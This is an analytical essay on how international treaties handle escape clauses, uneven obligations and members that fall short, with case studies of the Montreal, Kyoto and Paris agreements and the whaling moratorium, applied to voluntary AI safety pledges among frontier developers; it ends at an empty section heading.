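Downs and colleagues suggest that politicians may keep penalties low on purpose. A leader who expects to need to protect some industry one day has little reason to agree to a severe penalty for doing so. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) shows how an agreement can openly allow for such cases through an escape clause.

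In their model, two governments agree to keep trade barriers low, but in any period firms may press unexpectedly hard for protection. The clause lets a government raise its barriers for one period at an agreed price. The other government does not retaliate, partly because it may need the clause itself later. Each government then acts as follows:

- If breaking the rules would gain it less than the price, it keeps them.
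- If the gain exceeds the price and the price is affordable, it pays, raises its barriers and returns to the agreement in the next period.
- If both the gain and the price are above a critical level, it cheats and the agreement ends.

At the critical level, a government is indifferent between accepting the penalty for using the escape clause and leaving the agreement for good. A low penalty leads governments to use the clause constantly, while a very high one makes them leave when domestic pressure is severe. Rosendorff and Milner prove that some penalty makes an agreement with the clause at least as good for both governments as one without it.

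A government that pays to use the escape clause has kept the agreement, whereas forgiveness would let it fall short without paying. The price also reduces the need to judge excuses. In the model, each government knows how much pressure it faces at home but can't see the pressure on the other. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) also studies governments with such private information. Governments that could escape by pleading hardship would have reason to exaggerate it, but if they have to pay, they will use the clause only when relief from the pressure is worth the price.

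Someone still has to confirm that they have paid. Rosendorff and Milner give this task to an international institution, which tells the other members. Dai points out that institutions differ greatly in how they gather such information. For example, the organisation that checks compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty carries out both routine and special inspections.

Governments also look for less costly ways to escape their commitments. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that uses the escape clause has to compensate the exporters it harms or face equivalent retaliation. It can often impose duties at lower cost by accusing foreign firms of dumping (selling below fair value). Rosendorff and Milner report that governments had invoked the anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970.

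An AI pledge could similarly charge a company for missing a deadline. But a temporary tariff does limited damage, whereas an AI disaster could be irreversible, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. Paid exemptions are therefore better suited to late reports than to releasing a model that failed its tests.

### Different obligations for different members

Drafters may also be able to avoid choosing between a broad agreement and a deep one. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. Under that assumption, admitting a reluctant country weakens the standard for everyone. If members can instead accept different limits, the keen ones have no reason to relax theirs, because doing so would not make the agreement more attractive to the reluctant country.

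In one of his examples, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes the treaty's terms.

| | Proposer | Each of the three others | Fifth country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the fifth country | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Admitting the fifth country reduces total pollution by more than a third, even though it has by far the lightest obligation. The other three accept tighter limits because they benefit from its cuts.

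The fifth country would still be better off outside the treaty. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that a single refusal blocks the treaty and sends everyone back to negotiate. He acknowledges that real treaties don't usually require every relevant country to ratify. Members in his model also punish breaches by returning to their old emissions. The model is therefore no argument for forgiving broken promises, but it is some reason to give reluctant members promises they can keep. Such promises work less well for weakest-link risks, because the member with the lightest obligation limits everyone's protection.

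Lighter obligations can also become permanent. *Regime design and cooperation* (Castro, 2013) expects them to attract members but notes that countries with exemptions have an incentive to lobby to keep them, as happened in the climate regime. Many environmental agreements also require consensus, so members can often veto later decisions.

### Whether to start small or broad

If members do have to share one standard, the order in which they join matters. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that agreements that begin with a few committed states tend to become deeper than those that begin with many. In its model, members vote on a common policy, so reluctant states would weaken the policy if they joined early. The founders should therefore admit others only as they become willing to accept a high standard.

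Gilligan illustrates this reasoning with eleven hypothetical countries, ordered from most to least cooperative. Without an agreement, they would emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 units, a total of 66. If all eleven join and a majority sets the limit, the limit will be 6, the level the middle country prefers. If only the five most cooperative countries join, the limit will be 3. If no country raises its emissions to the limit, the broad agreement reduces the total to 51 and the small one only to 63.

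Starting small does better later if the other six countries come to accept the limit of 3, which would bring total emissions down to 30. Over ten years, this makes up for the early losses only if all six join within about six years. The comparison also favours the broad agreement by assuming that countries outvoted on the limit still sign. Gilligan objects to voting models because a state that loses the vote can refuse to join.

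Chayes and Chayes describe the opposite sequence, in which nearly everyone joins on easy terms and the obligations grow with experience. European governments began with a general agreement on air pollution in 1979, then added limits on sulphur in 1985 and nitrogen oxides in 1988. GATT also started broadly in 1947, with 23 members including highly protectionist countries such as India. Its members later agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers, but Downs and colleagues point out in their 1996 article that enforcement strengthened at the same time. Under GATT, the accused country could block retaliation, but under the World Trade Organization, a country that wins a dispute can retaliate unless all members agree to stop it.

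This suggests that a broad agreement can deepen if its members also increase the penalty for cheating. Trade is a favourable case, however, because members can deny outsiders low tariffs but cannot keep them from benefiting from cleaner air or fewer AI accidents. Downs and colleagues wrote in 1996 that they did not know whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a wide community.

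Tightening a broad pledge takes time, and so does expanding a small, strict group. Six years passed between Europe's general agreement on air pollution and its first limits on sulphur, and 24 years between the first limits on tanker discharges and the rule that worked. The AI race in Gan's illustrative model lasts only 18 months. On that timescale, signatories would have to tighten a broad pledge far faster than governments tightened these treaties, and a small group of careful developers would have little time to win over the rest.

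## What statistics on environmental treaties show

Both sides in the debate over compliance argued from treaties they had picked themselves. Other researchers have coded large numbers of agreements using a single set of criteria and compared them to test whether demanding treaties attract fewer members and whether joining changes members' behavior.

### Which treaties countries ratify

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006, from 1 to 180, and adjusted for older treaties having had more time to collect ratifications. They also recorded from the texts whether each treaty had numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, a procedure for settling disputes, technical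 or financial help for members, and a secretariat. They expected the first three to discourage countries from ratifying and the other three to encourage them.

The table shows how many more or fewer ratifications a treaty with each feature had than one without it, other things being equal. It also gives results from an earlier version of the paper by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, which had the same title and covered 212 treaties. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily account for them.

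| Treaty feature | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −13% (n.s.) | −30% |
| Monitoring | +9% (n.s.) | +6% (n.s.) |
| Enforcement | +1% (n.s.) | +6% (n.s.) |
| Dispute settlement | +121% (by an outside body), +74% (ad hoc), −19% (detailed procedure in the treaty, n.s.) | +29% |
| Help for all members | +81% | +79% |
| Help for developing countries | +446% | +648% |
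| Its own secretariat | −47% | −34% |

Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments don't have to weaken a treaty to gain members, because monitoring and enforcement did not reduce ratification and positive incentives increased it. But they concede that many of the monitoring and enforcement provisions may be little more than nominal. If so, the provisions gave countries no reason to stay out, because countries didn't expect to be penalized.

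The result for numerical targets changed between the two versions, and neither explains why. The margin of error is almost the same in both, so the estimate itself changed. The earlier main analysis included voting rules and regular meetings and split dispute settlement into three types, while the published one left out the first two and used a single measure of dispute settlement. These differences probably explain only part of the change, because Bernauer and colleagues report that their main results held when they put most of these details back. The other visible differences are a variable for majority voting and one treaty fewer, though the researchers may also have recoded some of the data.

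The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Allowing for sampling error, the earlier estimate is compatible with a range from a 37% loss of ratifications to a 23% gain, and the published estimate with a loss of 4% to 49%. Numerical targets probably deter some countries from ratifying, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

A numerical target can also be lenient. The limits in SALT II, for example, were precise but undemanding. Bernauer and colleagues gave a treaty the same code whether it required a cut of 1% or 90%, because finer scales proved unreliable across such different treaties. The 30% loss is therefore an estimate of the effect of being specific, and the study has no direct measure of how much a treaty required of its members. The result for secretariats may be the closest substitute, because Bernauer and colleagues suggest that treaties with their own secretariat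 tend to have more ambitious agendas. If so, the 34% shortfall is evidence for the trade-off that they play down, although it is no longer statistically significant when they leave out protocols.

Help for members had by far the largest effect. In this model the effects multiply, so a treaty with numerical targets and help for all members would get about 25% more ratifications than one with neither (0.70 × 1.79 = 1.25). Treaties that helped developing countries had more than seven times as many ratifications as those that offered no help. However, only 25 treaties in the earlier version's data helped developing countries, including famous ones such as the UN climate convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Negotiators are most likely to offer help when they need nearly every country to join, as Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the effect may reflect that need.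 But the effect was stronger among the poorest countries, which suggests that the money mattered. It would matter less to frontier AI developers, since a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to test it.

More fundamentally, the data contain only treaties that governments managed to conclude. If negotiators expect a strict text to fail, they may soften it or give up, so the strict version never appears in the statistics. Bernauer and colleagues reply that if bargaining removed everything unpopular, all treaties would attract similar numbers of countries, which they don't. But this shows only that bargaining leaves some unpopular terms in place. They also repeated the analysis separately for rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies, with similar results. Even so, they accept that they probably underestimate how much specific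 obligations deter countries.

### Lighter duties for some members

Castro looked beyond ratification to whether members complied and whether agreements solved the problems they addressed. She used 172 expert assessments of 23 environmental regimes (sets of related agreements) during different periods. She compared agreements that treat all members alike with agreements that put members into different categories, as the climate convention does when it gives emissions duties only to some countries.

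Countries ratified agreements with separate categories 2.4 to 4.4 years sooner on average, but the share of relevant countries that joined was not significantly higher. For an otherwise average agreement, separate categories raised the likelihood of compliance by 15% and lowered the likelihood of solving the problem by 30%. These results would make sense if lighter duties are easier to keep but achieve less, and they fit Downs and colleagues' warning against reading too much into a good compliance record.

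Castro also tested more direct forms of leniency, such as grace periods, softer treatment of breaches and flexible reporting. She found no significant effect on participation, compliance or problem-solving. A managerial approach to compliance made no clear difference either. These results are closely relevant to partial compliance, but they support neither side, because most of her tests had only about 80 to 100 usable observations and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

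Agreements with denser and more specific rules did better at both compliance and problem-solving, with no clear loss of members. This seems to conflict with the published finding on numerical targets, possibly because countries accept detailed rules mainly where they already want to act. The data can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because experts judged whether each agreement had caused an improvement, and several of Castro's main results are only weakly significant.

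### Whether members cut their emissions

Ratification is a poor measure of effort. Bernauer and colleagues count 109 ratifications of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but fewer than 40 countries had emissions targets under it. Their count also gives every country equal weight, so the United States, which never ratified and produced 17% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005, counts no more than Monaco.

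*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* examines emissions themselves and estimates what members would have emitted without the treaty. Checking only whether members met their targets would be misleading, because the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions in much of the world, including in countries without targets.

To deal with self-selection, it first examines which countries took on targets. Rich democracies were much more likely to do so, while countries more vulnerable to climate change were less likely. It then uses generalized synthetic control, which fits a statistical model to emissions in countries outside the treaty, adjusts it to match each member's emissions before the treaty took effect, and projects those emissions forward. The estimated effect is the gap between the projection and the member's actual emissions.

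In a model that leaves out wealth and democracy, Kyoto members' emissions were lower than projected by about 25% of their 1990 level, a statistically significant effect. The effect disappears when those two variables are added. Much of the treaty's apparent effect may therefore have been due to the kind of country that joined.

The paper's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that Kyoto did not lower emissions. The margin of error around the second estimate includes reductions of up to about 16% of 1990 emissions, far more than the average Kyoto target of a 3.3% cut from that level. The analysis also treats Kyoto as starting in 2005, when it came into force. If countries began cutting emissions soon after the negotiations ended in 1997, those early cuts would become part of the baseline and make the treaty look less effective.

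Earlier studies of Kyoto, by Maamoun, by Almer and Winkler, and by Grunewald and Martínez-Zarzoso, reached mixed conclusions, which *Collective Reciprocity* attributes to differences in their statistical models. Researchers also disagree about which countries to count as members. Canada withdrew in 2011, shortly before the end of the period its target covered. Maamoun counts it as a non-participant, while *Collective Reciprocity* counts it as a member that failed to comply. Leaving out a country that quits because it is falling short can make an agreement look more effective. The same problem would arise in evaluating an AI pledge that a company had quit.

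The 2015 Paris Agreement is harder to test because almost every country made some commitment. The paper therefore compares 40 countries that made stringent pledges with countries that made weaker ones. It counts a pledge as stringent if it sets an absolute limit on emissions, doesn't depend on foreign aid and covers at least six of the seven main greenhouse gases. China's pledge counts as weak because it covers only carbon dioxide and limits emissions per unit of economic output. The paper finds no significant difference between the two groups' emissions from 2016 to 2022, although its estimate is compatible with a reduction of up to about 8% of 1990 emissions. If Paris had led both groups to cut emissions equally, this comparison would not show it.

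As a check, the paper applies the same method to the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol that limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that are also powerful greenhouse gases. Countries with stringent commitments reduced their yearly HFC emissions by an amount equal to about 12% of their 1990 level. The method can therefore detect an effect of that size for Kigali and probably for Paris. It is less likely to detect one for Kyoto, where the margin of error is more than twice as large.

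The paper attributes the contrast to how each agreement punishes countries that stay out or break the rules. Kigali restricts trade with them and reserves financial help for those that comply, so the penalty falls on the offender. Under Kyoto and Paris, the main threat is that other countries will also stop cutting emissions, which hurts everyone. But Kigali also covers a much narrower set of chemicals and, according to the paper, HFC emissions may be easier to change, so Kigali's success alone can't show which difference mattered.

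### Ambition and compliance under Paris

An effective climate agreement needs broad participation, high ambition and sufficient compliance at the same time. In *Participation, ambition and compliance*, Tørstad (2020) called this the effectiveness trilemma and concluded that the Paris Agreement had the potential to overcome it. He used a formula to assess the ambition of the pledges and found that they were an important improvement on business as usual. After interviewing 21 climate negotiators and observers, he rated the prospects for compliance as moderately positive.

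Those interviews provided only forecasts, some from people who had helped negotiate the agreement. The emissions data to 2022 are less encouraging. Stringent Paris pledges averaged a cut of 27.5%, about eight times the Kyoto average, and more countries made them. So participation and stated ambition rose together, but there was no measurable difference in emissions over the first seven years. Most of the pledges run to 2030, so compliance could still improve.

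Pressure for stronger pledges may make compliance harder. Stankovic, Hovi and Skodvin (2023), in *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance*, point out that governments face growing social pressure to promise more, while the agreement has no mechanism to enforce those promises. A government can relieve that pressure immediately by announcing a higher target, but it bears the cost of meeting the target later.

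### When an agreement gains members

Most of these studies compare different agreements, but a single agreement can also change as it grows. Trade offers a good test because researchers can measure how much members trade. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (*Political Research Quarterly*), Bearce and Eldredge estimated how much joint membership in GATT or the World Trade Organization raised trade, and whether that effect changed with the number of members. They used a gravity model, a standard statistical model of trade between pairs of countries. Both institutions increased trade most when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, the effect declined and eventually became statistically insignificant.

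In an earlier draft, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) blame consensus decision-making. Each new member could veto stricter rules, so governments could replace forbidden tariffs with other barriers that the members never managed to ban. Consensus also weakened enforcement, because even under the WTO's tougher rules any member could block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 only one judge remained on a body that needs three to hear a case.

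This is some of the best evidence that broad membership can reduce an agreement's effect, but other explanations are possible. GATT's membership grew over time, so its influence is hard to separate from that of other changes over the same decades. Bearce and colleagues cite the view that tariffs were very high after the Second World War, so GATT's founders had easy cuts to make. Later rounds might have achieved less even if no other country had joined.

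Studies of trade also disagree about when the trade-off appears. Bearce and colleagues note that comparisons of agreements at their creation find little sign of it, which they consider consistent with Gilligan's argument about letting members accept different limits. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov instead expect the trade-off in the first agreement among a large group of states, whose preferences differ widely, but not in the agreements that follow.

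If consensus is the cause, the danger of admitting reluctant members depends on who controls later revisions. Companies that negotiate a pledge among themselves and revise it by consensus could repeat GATT's experience. The AI Office handles revisions to the EU code, so a reluctant company can decline a stricter version without blocking it for the others.

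## Three treaties compared: Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

A close look at individual treaties can show how members dealt with a country that broke its promises, which statistics on many treaties can't. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 are useful to compare because largely the same governments negotiated all three but chose different designs. Montreal combined strict deadlines with help for members and restrictions on trade with non-members. Kyoto set binding targets for a minority of countries, and Paris lets every country choose its own targets.

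### The trade ban in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1987, governments promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries to the start of 1996. The tightening did not drive members away, as membership grew over the same years and eventually included every country.

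Part of the reason is that the treaty required less of poorer countries and helped them pay to comply. Developing countries that used few of these chemicals had about ten more years to give them up. Since 1991, richer members have contributed to a Multilateral Fund that covers these countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes.

Countries that stayed outside the treaty also faced trade restrictions. Under Article 4 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, except those that can prove they meet the limits anyway. The ban therefore penalises non-members mainly for failing to meet the limits rather than for not signing.

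In the ten-player example, a player gains (*s* − 1)²/2 by leaving a fixed standard of *s* units. Suppose that, under such a ban, every remaining member stops trading with a player that leaves, and each lost trading partner lowers its payoff by 1 unit. If nine members remain, the player loses 9 units, which is enough to sustain a standard of about 5.2 units each. If three remain, it loses 3 units, which sustains a standard of only about 3.4. A larger membership can therefore support a stricter agreement under a trade ban, the reverse of the trade-off in the coalition models. This assumes that members carry out the ban even though they lose some trade too.

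The ban also applies separately to each amendment that adds chemicals to the list. In 2009, Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which companies had adopted as a substitute for CFCs, to a country that had not ratified two of the amendments. According to *Decision XXIII/27*, published by the UN Environment Programme, this put Russia in breach, but the members took no further action because Russia had since improved its controls. A country that refuses a stricter version of the treaty risks losing trade in the newly listed chemicals, which helps explain how governments could tighten the treaty so often after the first members had joined.

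### How the members handled Russia's breach

The Protocol has a procedure for members that fall short, which the United Nations reproduced in a 1993 handbook on the treaty. It works in four steps:

1. A government that can't comply despite its best efforts reports itself to the secretariat. The secretariat or another member can also raise a suspected breach.
2. An Implementation Committee of ten governments collects information and looks for an amicable solution. A government may not help to draft the recommendation on its own case.
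3. The committee reports to the annual meeting of all the members, which decides what to do.
4. The meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade and to receive funding.

The first serious test came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine jointly stated that they might miss their obligations, and the head of the Russian government then sent an official message on 26 May 1995. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* shows that the Implementation Committee treated the joint statement as a self-report. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995) records that Russia and Bulgaria were members of the committee when it met that August.

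In December 1995, the full membership asked Russia for more information and supported international aid to help it comply, with payments depending on its cooperation with the committee. The members also tried to limit Russia's exports of the chemicals largely to other former Soviet states, but Russia objected. UNEP's *Decision VII/19* sets out a similar case that the members opened on Ukraine.

As expected, Russia missed the 1996 deadline. In UNEP's *Decision VIII/25*, the members formally found it in breach but noted its considerable progress. In a follow-up decision published by UNEP, they expected another breach in 1997 and asked how far Russia was recycling old CFCs instead of making new ones. Several countries had also supplied details of their trade with Russia, which the committee could use to check Russia's figures.

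Russia's consumption of CFCs, weighted by how much damage each chemical does to ozone, fell by 41%, from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. These figures appear in a later decision, published by UNEP, in which the treaty's members accepted that Russia would probably remain in breach until at least 2000 and would need a review every year. From 1998, they applied a standard formula to former communist countries in breach. A country that met the dates in its plan would keep its aid and its standing as a member. If it missed them, the other members could consider cutting off its trade in the chemicals.

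The money mattered because Russia, as an industrialised country, could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, made $10 million available, and a World Bank initiative raised more to compensate Russian producers for closing their factories. According to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, Klaus Toepfer, then head of UNEP, said the closures would remove half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in firefighting). Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late.

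The delay contributed to smuggling of CFCs into the United States and Europe in the mid-1990s, and much of the illegal supply appears to have come from Russia. But Russia's legal consumption in 1996 was only about 1% of what the world had used ten years earlier, and damage to the ozone layer increases with each tonne emitted. Members could therefore roughly estimate the harm they were accepting to keep Russia in the treaty.

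Victor's *The Early Operation of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* concluded after six years that the procedure had already contributed significantly to the treaty's success. Later practice was similar. UNEP's *Non-compliance by individual parties* lists five decisions that the members took on Armenia between 2001 and 2006.

This case supports both sides of the argument over compliance. Russia lacked the means to comply, admitted it in advance and responded to help, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. But its aid had conditions, its exports faced restrictions and the members kept a trade penalty in reserve, as Downs and colleagues would advise. The case shows that members can forgive a missed deadline without abandoning the obligation, as long as they set new deadlines and check whether they are met. Because the members never imposed the full penalty on Russia, the case can't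 show how much the threat contributed.

### Kyoto and the penalty a country could avoid by leaving

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. In July 1997, before the negotiations finished, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also committing developing countries in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

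Under its minimum participation clause, Kyoto would take effect only once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for about 17%, so without the United States the treaty could not take effect unless Russia joined. Russia used this to obtain more generous credit for its forests and European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. Its target was already lenient, since it only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third when its economy collapsed. The clause prevented the treaty from taking effect with too few members, but it also let a reluctant country demand concessions in return for ratifying.

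On paper, Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was severe. A country had to make up its excess emissions in the next period, with 30% added, and lost the right to sell emissions allowances. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. A country that stayed at that level throughout the period would exceed its target by about 23% of its 1990 emissions each year and, with the penalty, would owe about 30% of its 1990 emissions for each year.

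A country could escape the debt, however, because it came due only in a later period, for which each government negotiated its own target. A government could ask for a looser target or refuse one altogether, as Japan and Russia did. The Protocol also required an amendment to make such penalties legally binding, and governments never adopted one.

Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended and well before anyone could formally find that Canada had missed its target. The environment minister, Peter Kent, had said that meeting the target would mean spending about C$14 billion on other countries' allowances. Canada received much criticism but paid no fine and faced no trade restrictions.

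Strict terms were only part of the reason Canada withdrew. Its government had changed in 2006, and the new one objected that Kyoto placed no limits on the United States or China. But the case shows why penalties have limited force in any agreement that members can leave. If the penalty for staying is worse than the consequences of leaving, a member that has fallen short will prefer to leave, and a harsher penalty only strengthens that preference.

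Kyoto's compliance body had more success when it could withhold something a country wanted. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because Greece's system for reporting emissions was inadequate. Greece improved the system and regained its right to trade within the year.

### Paris and the gap between pledges and goals

The Paris Agreement aims to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Each country sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and has to submit a more ambitious one every five years. The agreement doesn't oblige countries to meet their targets. They also have to report on their progress every two years. Experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions about them. A compliance committee can help countries that fail to submit their documents, but it can't impose penalties.

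Nearly every country accepted these terms, and most of them take part in the review. By November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new targets and 140 had submitted their first progress reports, which were due by the end of 2024. Experts had completed 112 reviews, and 80 parties were going through the discussion with other governments. These figures come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the UN climate conference COP31. About a quarter of the agreement's roughly 190 members had therefore filed no progress report almost two years after the deadline. Some of them had no strict duty to report, since the least developed countries and small island states may do so at their own discretion.

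The targets themselves fall far short of the goal. UNEP's annual assessment now treats a temporary rise above 1.5°C as unavoidable. It instead describes a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares the cuts that this path requires with those that countries would make if they kept all their current pledges:

| Cut from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
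|---|---|---|
| Required for the path back to 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |
| Current pledges, fully kept | 5–8% | 11–15% |

In 2035, the gap would be 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, compared with 58.4 billion tonnes emitted in 2025. Even a path that keeps warming below 2°C would require 6 billion tonnes of cuts beyond the pledges, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Both gaps assume that countries also keep the pledges that depend on outside help or other circumstances. The UN climate secretariat estimates that pledges would cut emissions by only 6% by 2035, as Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reported. This estimate looks worse partly because the secretariat measures from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025.

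UNEP expects warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C if they keep their current policies, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate* (2026). Fully enforcing the pledges would therefore lower warming by about 0.2°C and still leave it at least 0.6°C above the Paris goal. By this measure, the main weakness of Paris is that countries promise too little.

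Supporters can point to a large fall in projected warming since the agreement began. Some earlier projections were above 4°C, according to the COP31 draft. Cheaper solar and wind power explain part of that fall, and the statistical comparison of stringent and weaker Paris pledges found no clear effect on emissions. Projected warming also rose slightly between 2025 and 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected 2.3–2.5°C with pledges fully kept. UNEP attributes the higher 2026 figure to the American withdrawal from Paris and to revised estimates of past emissions.

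That withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after President Trump's government gave notice, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The country had first left in November 2020, and President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office in January 2021. This time the government is also leaving the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which Paris rests. That exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so in December 2026 the United States is still a party to the convention but not to Paris. The only other countries outside Paris are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to VOVWORLD's *US to withdraw from climate deal on Jan. 27, 2026, says UN*.

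The United States sent no official delegation to COP31. Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that American lawmakers and governors attended anyway and promised that the country would return. Leaving the convention may make a return harder, because only its members can join Paris, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would need a new Senate vote.

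Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, argued in UNFCCC's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that the withdrawal would harm American jobs and living standards. If he is right, the damage will come from climate change and lost opportunities, because Paris does not penalize countries that leave. Its lenient terms made it easy for the United States to join and to leave. They may also have helped limit the effect of its departure, because other countries' targets do not depend on American membership and most of those countries kept submitting new ones.

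Near-universal membership has also made it hard for members to agree on anything stricter. At COP31, the EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change blocked the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear language on reducing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). About 80 countries separately endorsed a target of getting 35% of their final energy use from electricity by 2035. Smaller groups can go further without leaving the main agreement, although such pledges are voluntary too.

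### Whaling: strict terms and a member that left

In 1982, most members of the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which began in the 1985–86 season. Members that formally objected did not have to obey, and Norway still hunts whales on this basis. Japan also objected, but it withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to cut Japan's access to fish in American waters. The United States ended that access by 1988 anyway, so it could not use the same threat again.

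For three decades, Japan remained a member of the International Whaling Commission and killed whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan revised the programme and continued whaling. In September 2018, the Commission rejected Japan's proposal to resume some commercial whaling, and Japan left on 30 June 2019. Its ships began commercial hunting in Japanese waters the next day.

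The Commission's strictness led Japan to leave, but this may have done the whales little harm. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it had been killing about 333 minke whales a year, because it no longer had an exemption there. Tolerating Japan's research programme had kept it in the Commission, but had also let it continue whaling in waters where the moratorium was meant to stop it. Leniency is worth less when a member uses its membership as cover for conduct the agreement prohibits.

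### What leaving cost

The four agreements differed more in the price of leaving than in the severity of their language.

| Agreement | Main response to a shortfall | Who left or stayed out | What an outsider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | New plan, conditional aid, warning | No member has ever left | Trade in the controlled chemicals, access to aid |
| Kyoto | Larger cuts in the next period | The US never ratified; Canada left in 2012 | Emissions trading, some reputation |
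| Paris | Reporting and review | The US left in 2020 and again in 2026 | A vote in the negotiations, some reputation |
| Whaling moratorium | Criticism and a court ruling | Japan left in 2019 | A vote and the research exemption |

The strictness of a treaty's terms did not alone determine who stayed, since Montreal kept its members under strict terms and Paris lost the United States under lenient ones. Besides their penalties for leaving, the treaties differed in what they regulated. CFCs were a small part of the economy and chemical companies could make substitutes, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. A trade ban might not have saved Kyoto, because governments would have had to restrict trade in almost everything that takes energy to make. They might also have been unwilling to impose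 a ban with the United States outside the treaty.

### What carries over to AI pledges

AI resembles the ozone case most closely in having few producers. A small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and only a few companies build frontier models. The signatories of an AI pledge could therefore review each member's missed deadlines every year, as the Implementation Committee did with Russia's. This would be much harder with the thousands of companies that only use AI.

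AI safety is harder to measure than CFCs. Officials could count tonnes of CFCs and compare an exporter's figures with an importer's, but AI safety has no equivalent unit. An outsider can check whether a company published a report or ran a test, but not so easily whether the test would have found a dangerous capability. Montreal's members could see that Russia was 41% closer to its goal after a year, while a group of AI developers could rarely measure a lagging member's progress on safety that precisely.

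Substitutes made it easier to comply with the Montreal Protocol, because a refrigerator maker could replace CFCs and still sell refrigerators. In AI, substitutes can make it harder to withhold a model, since the developer may have nothing comparable to sell and its customers can turn to a competitor's model. The ozone case is therefore a better guide to promises that leave the product on sale, such as stronger security or safeguards against misuse, than to promises to delay a release.

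Trade leverage exists in AI, but the companies that sign a pledge mostly don't control it. Frontier developers need advanced chips, data centres and access to large markets. Governments can make any of these conditional on safety measures, whereas companies that agreed to cut off a rival could break competition law. Without government support, a voluntary pledge is therefore closer to Paris, where a member loses little by leaving. The other signatories also have less reason to expect that a member they forgive will eventually comply.

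How long members can wait for a late one also depends on the kind of harm. Russia's extra CFCs added gradually to a worldwide total, so the other members could wait five years. Where an AI risk depends on the least careful developer, a single late member could undo everyone else's work in that time.

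## Laboratory games on joining, promising and falling short

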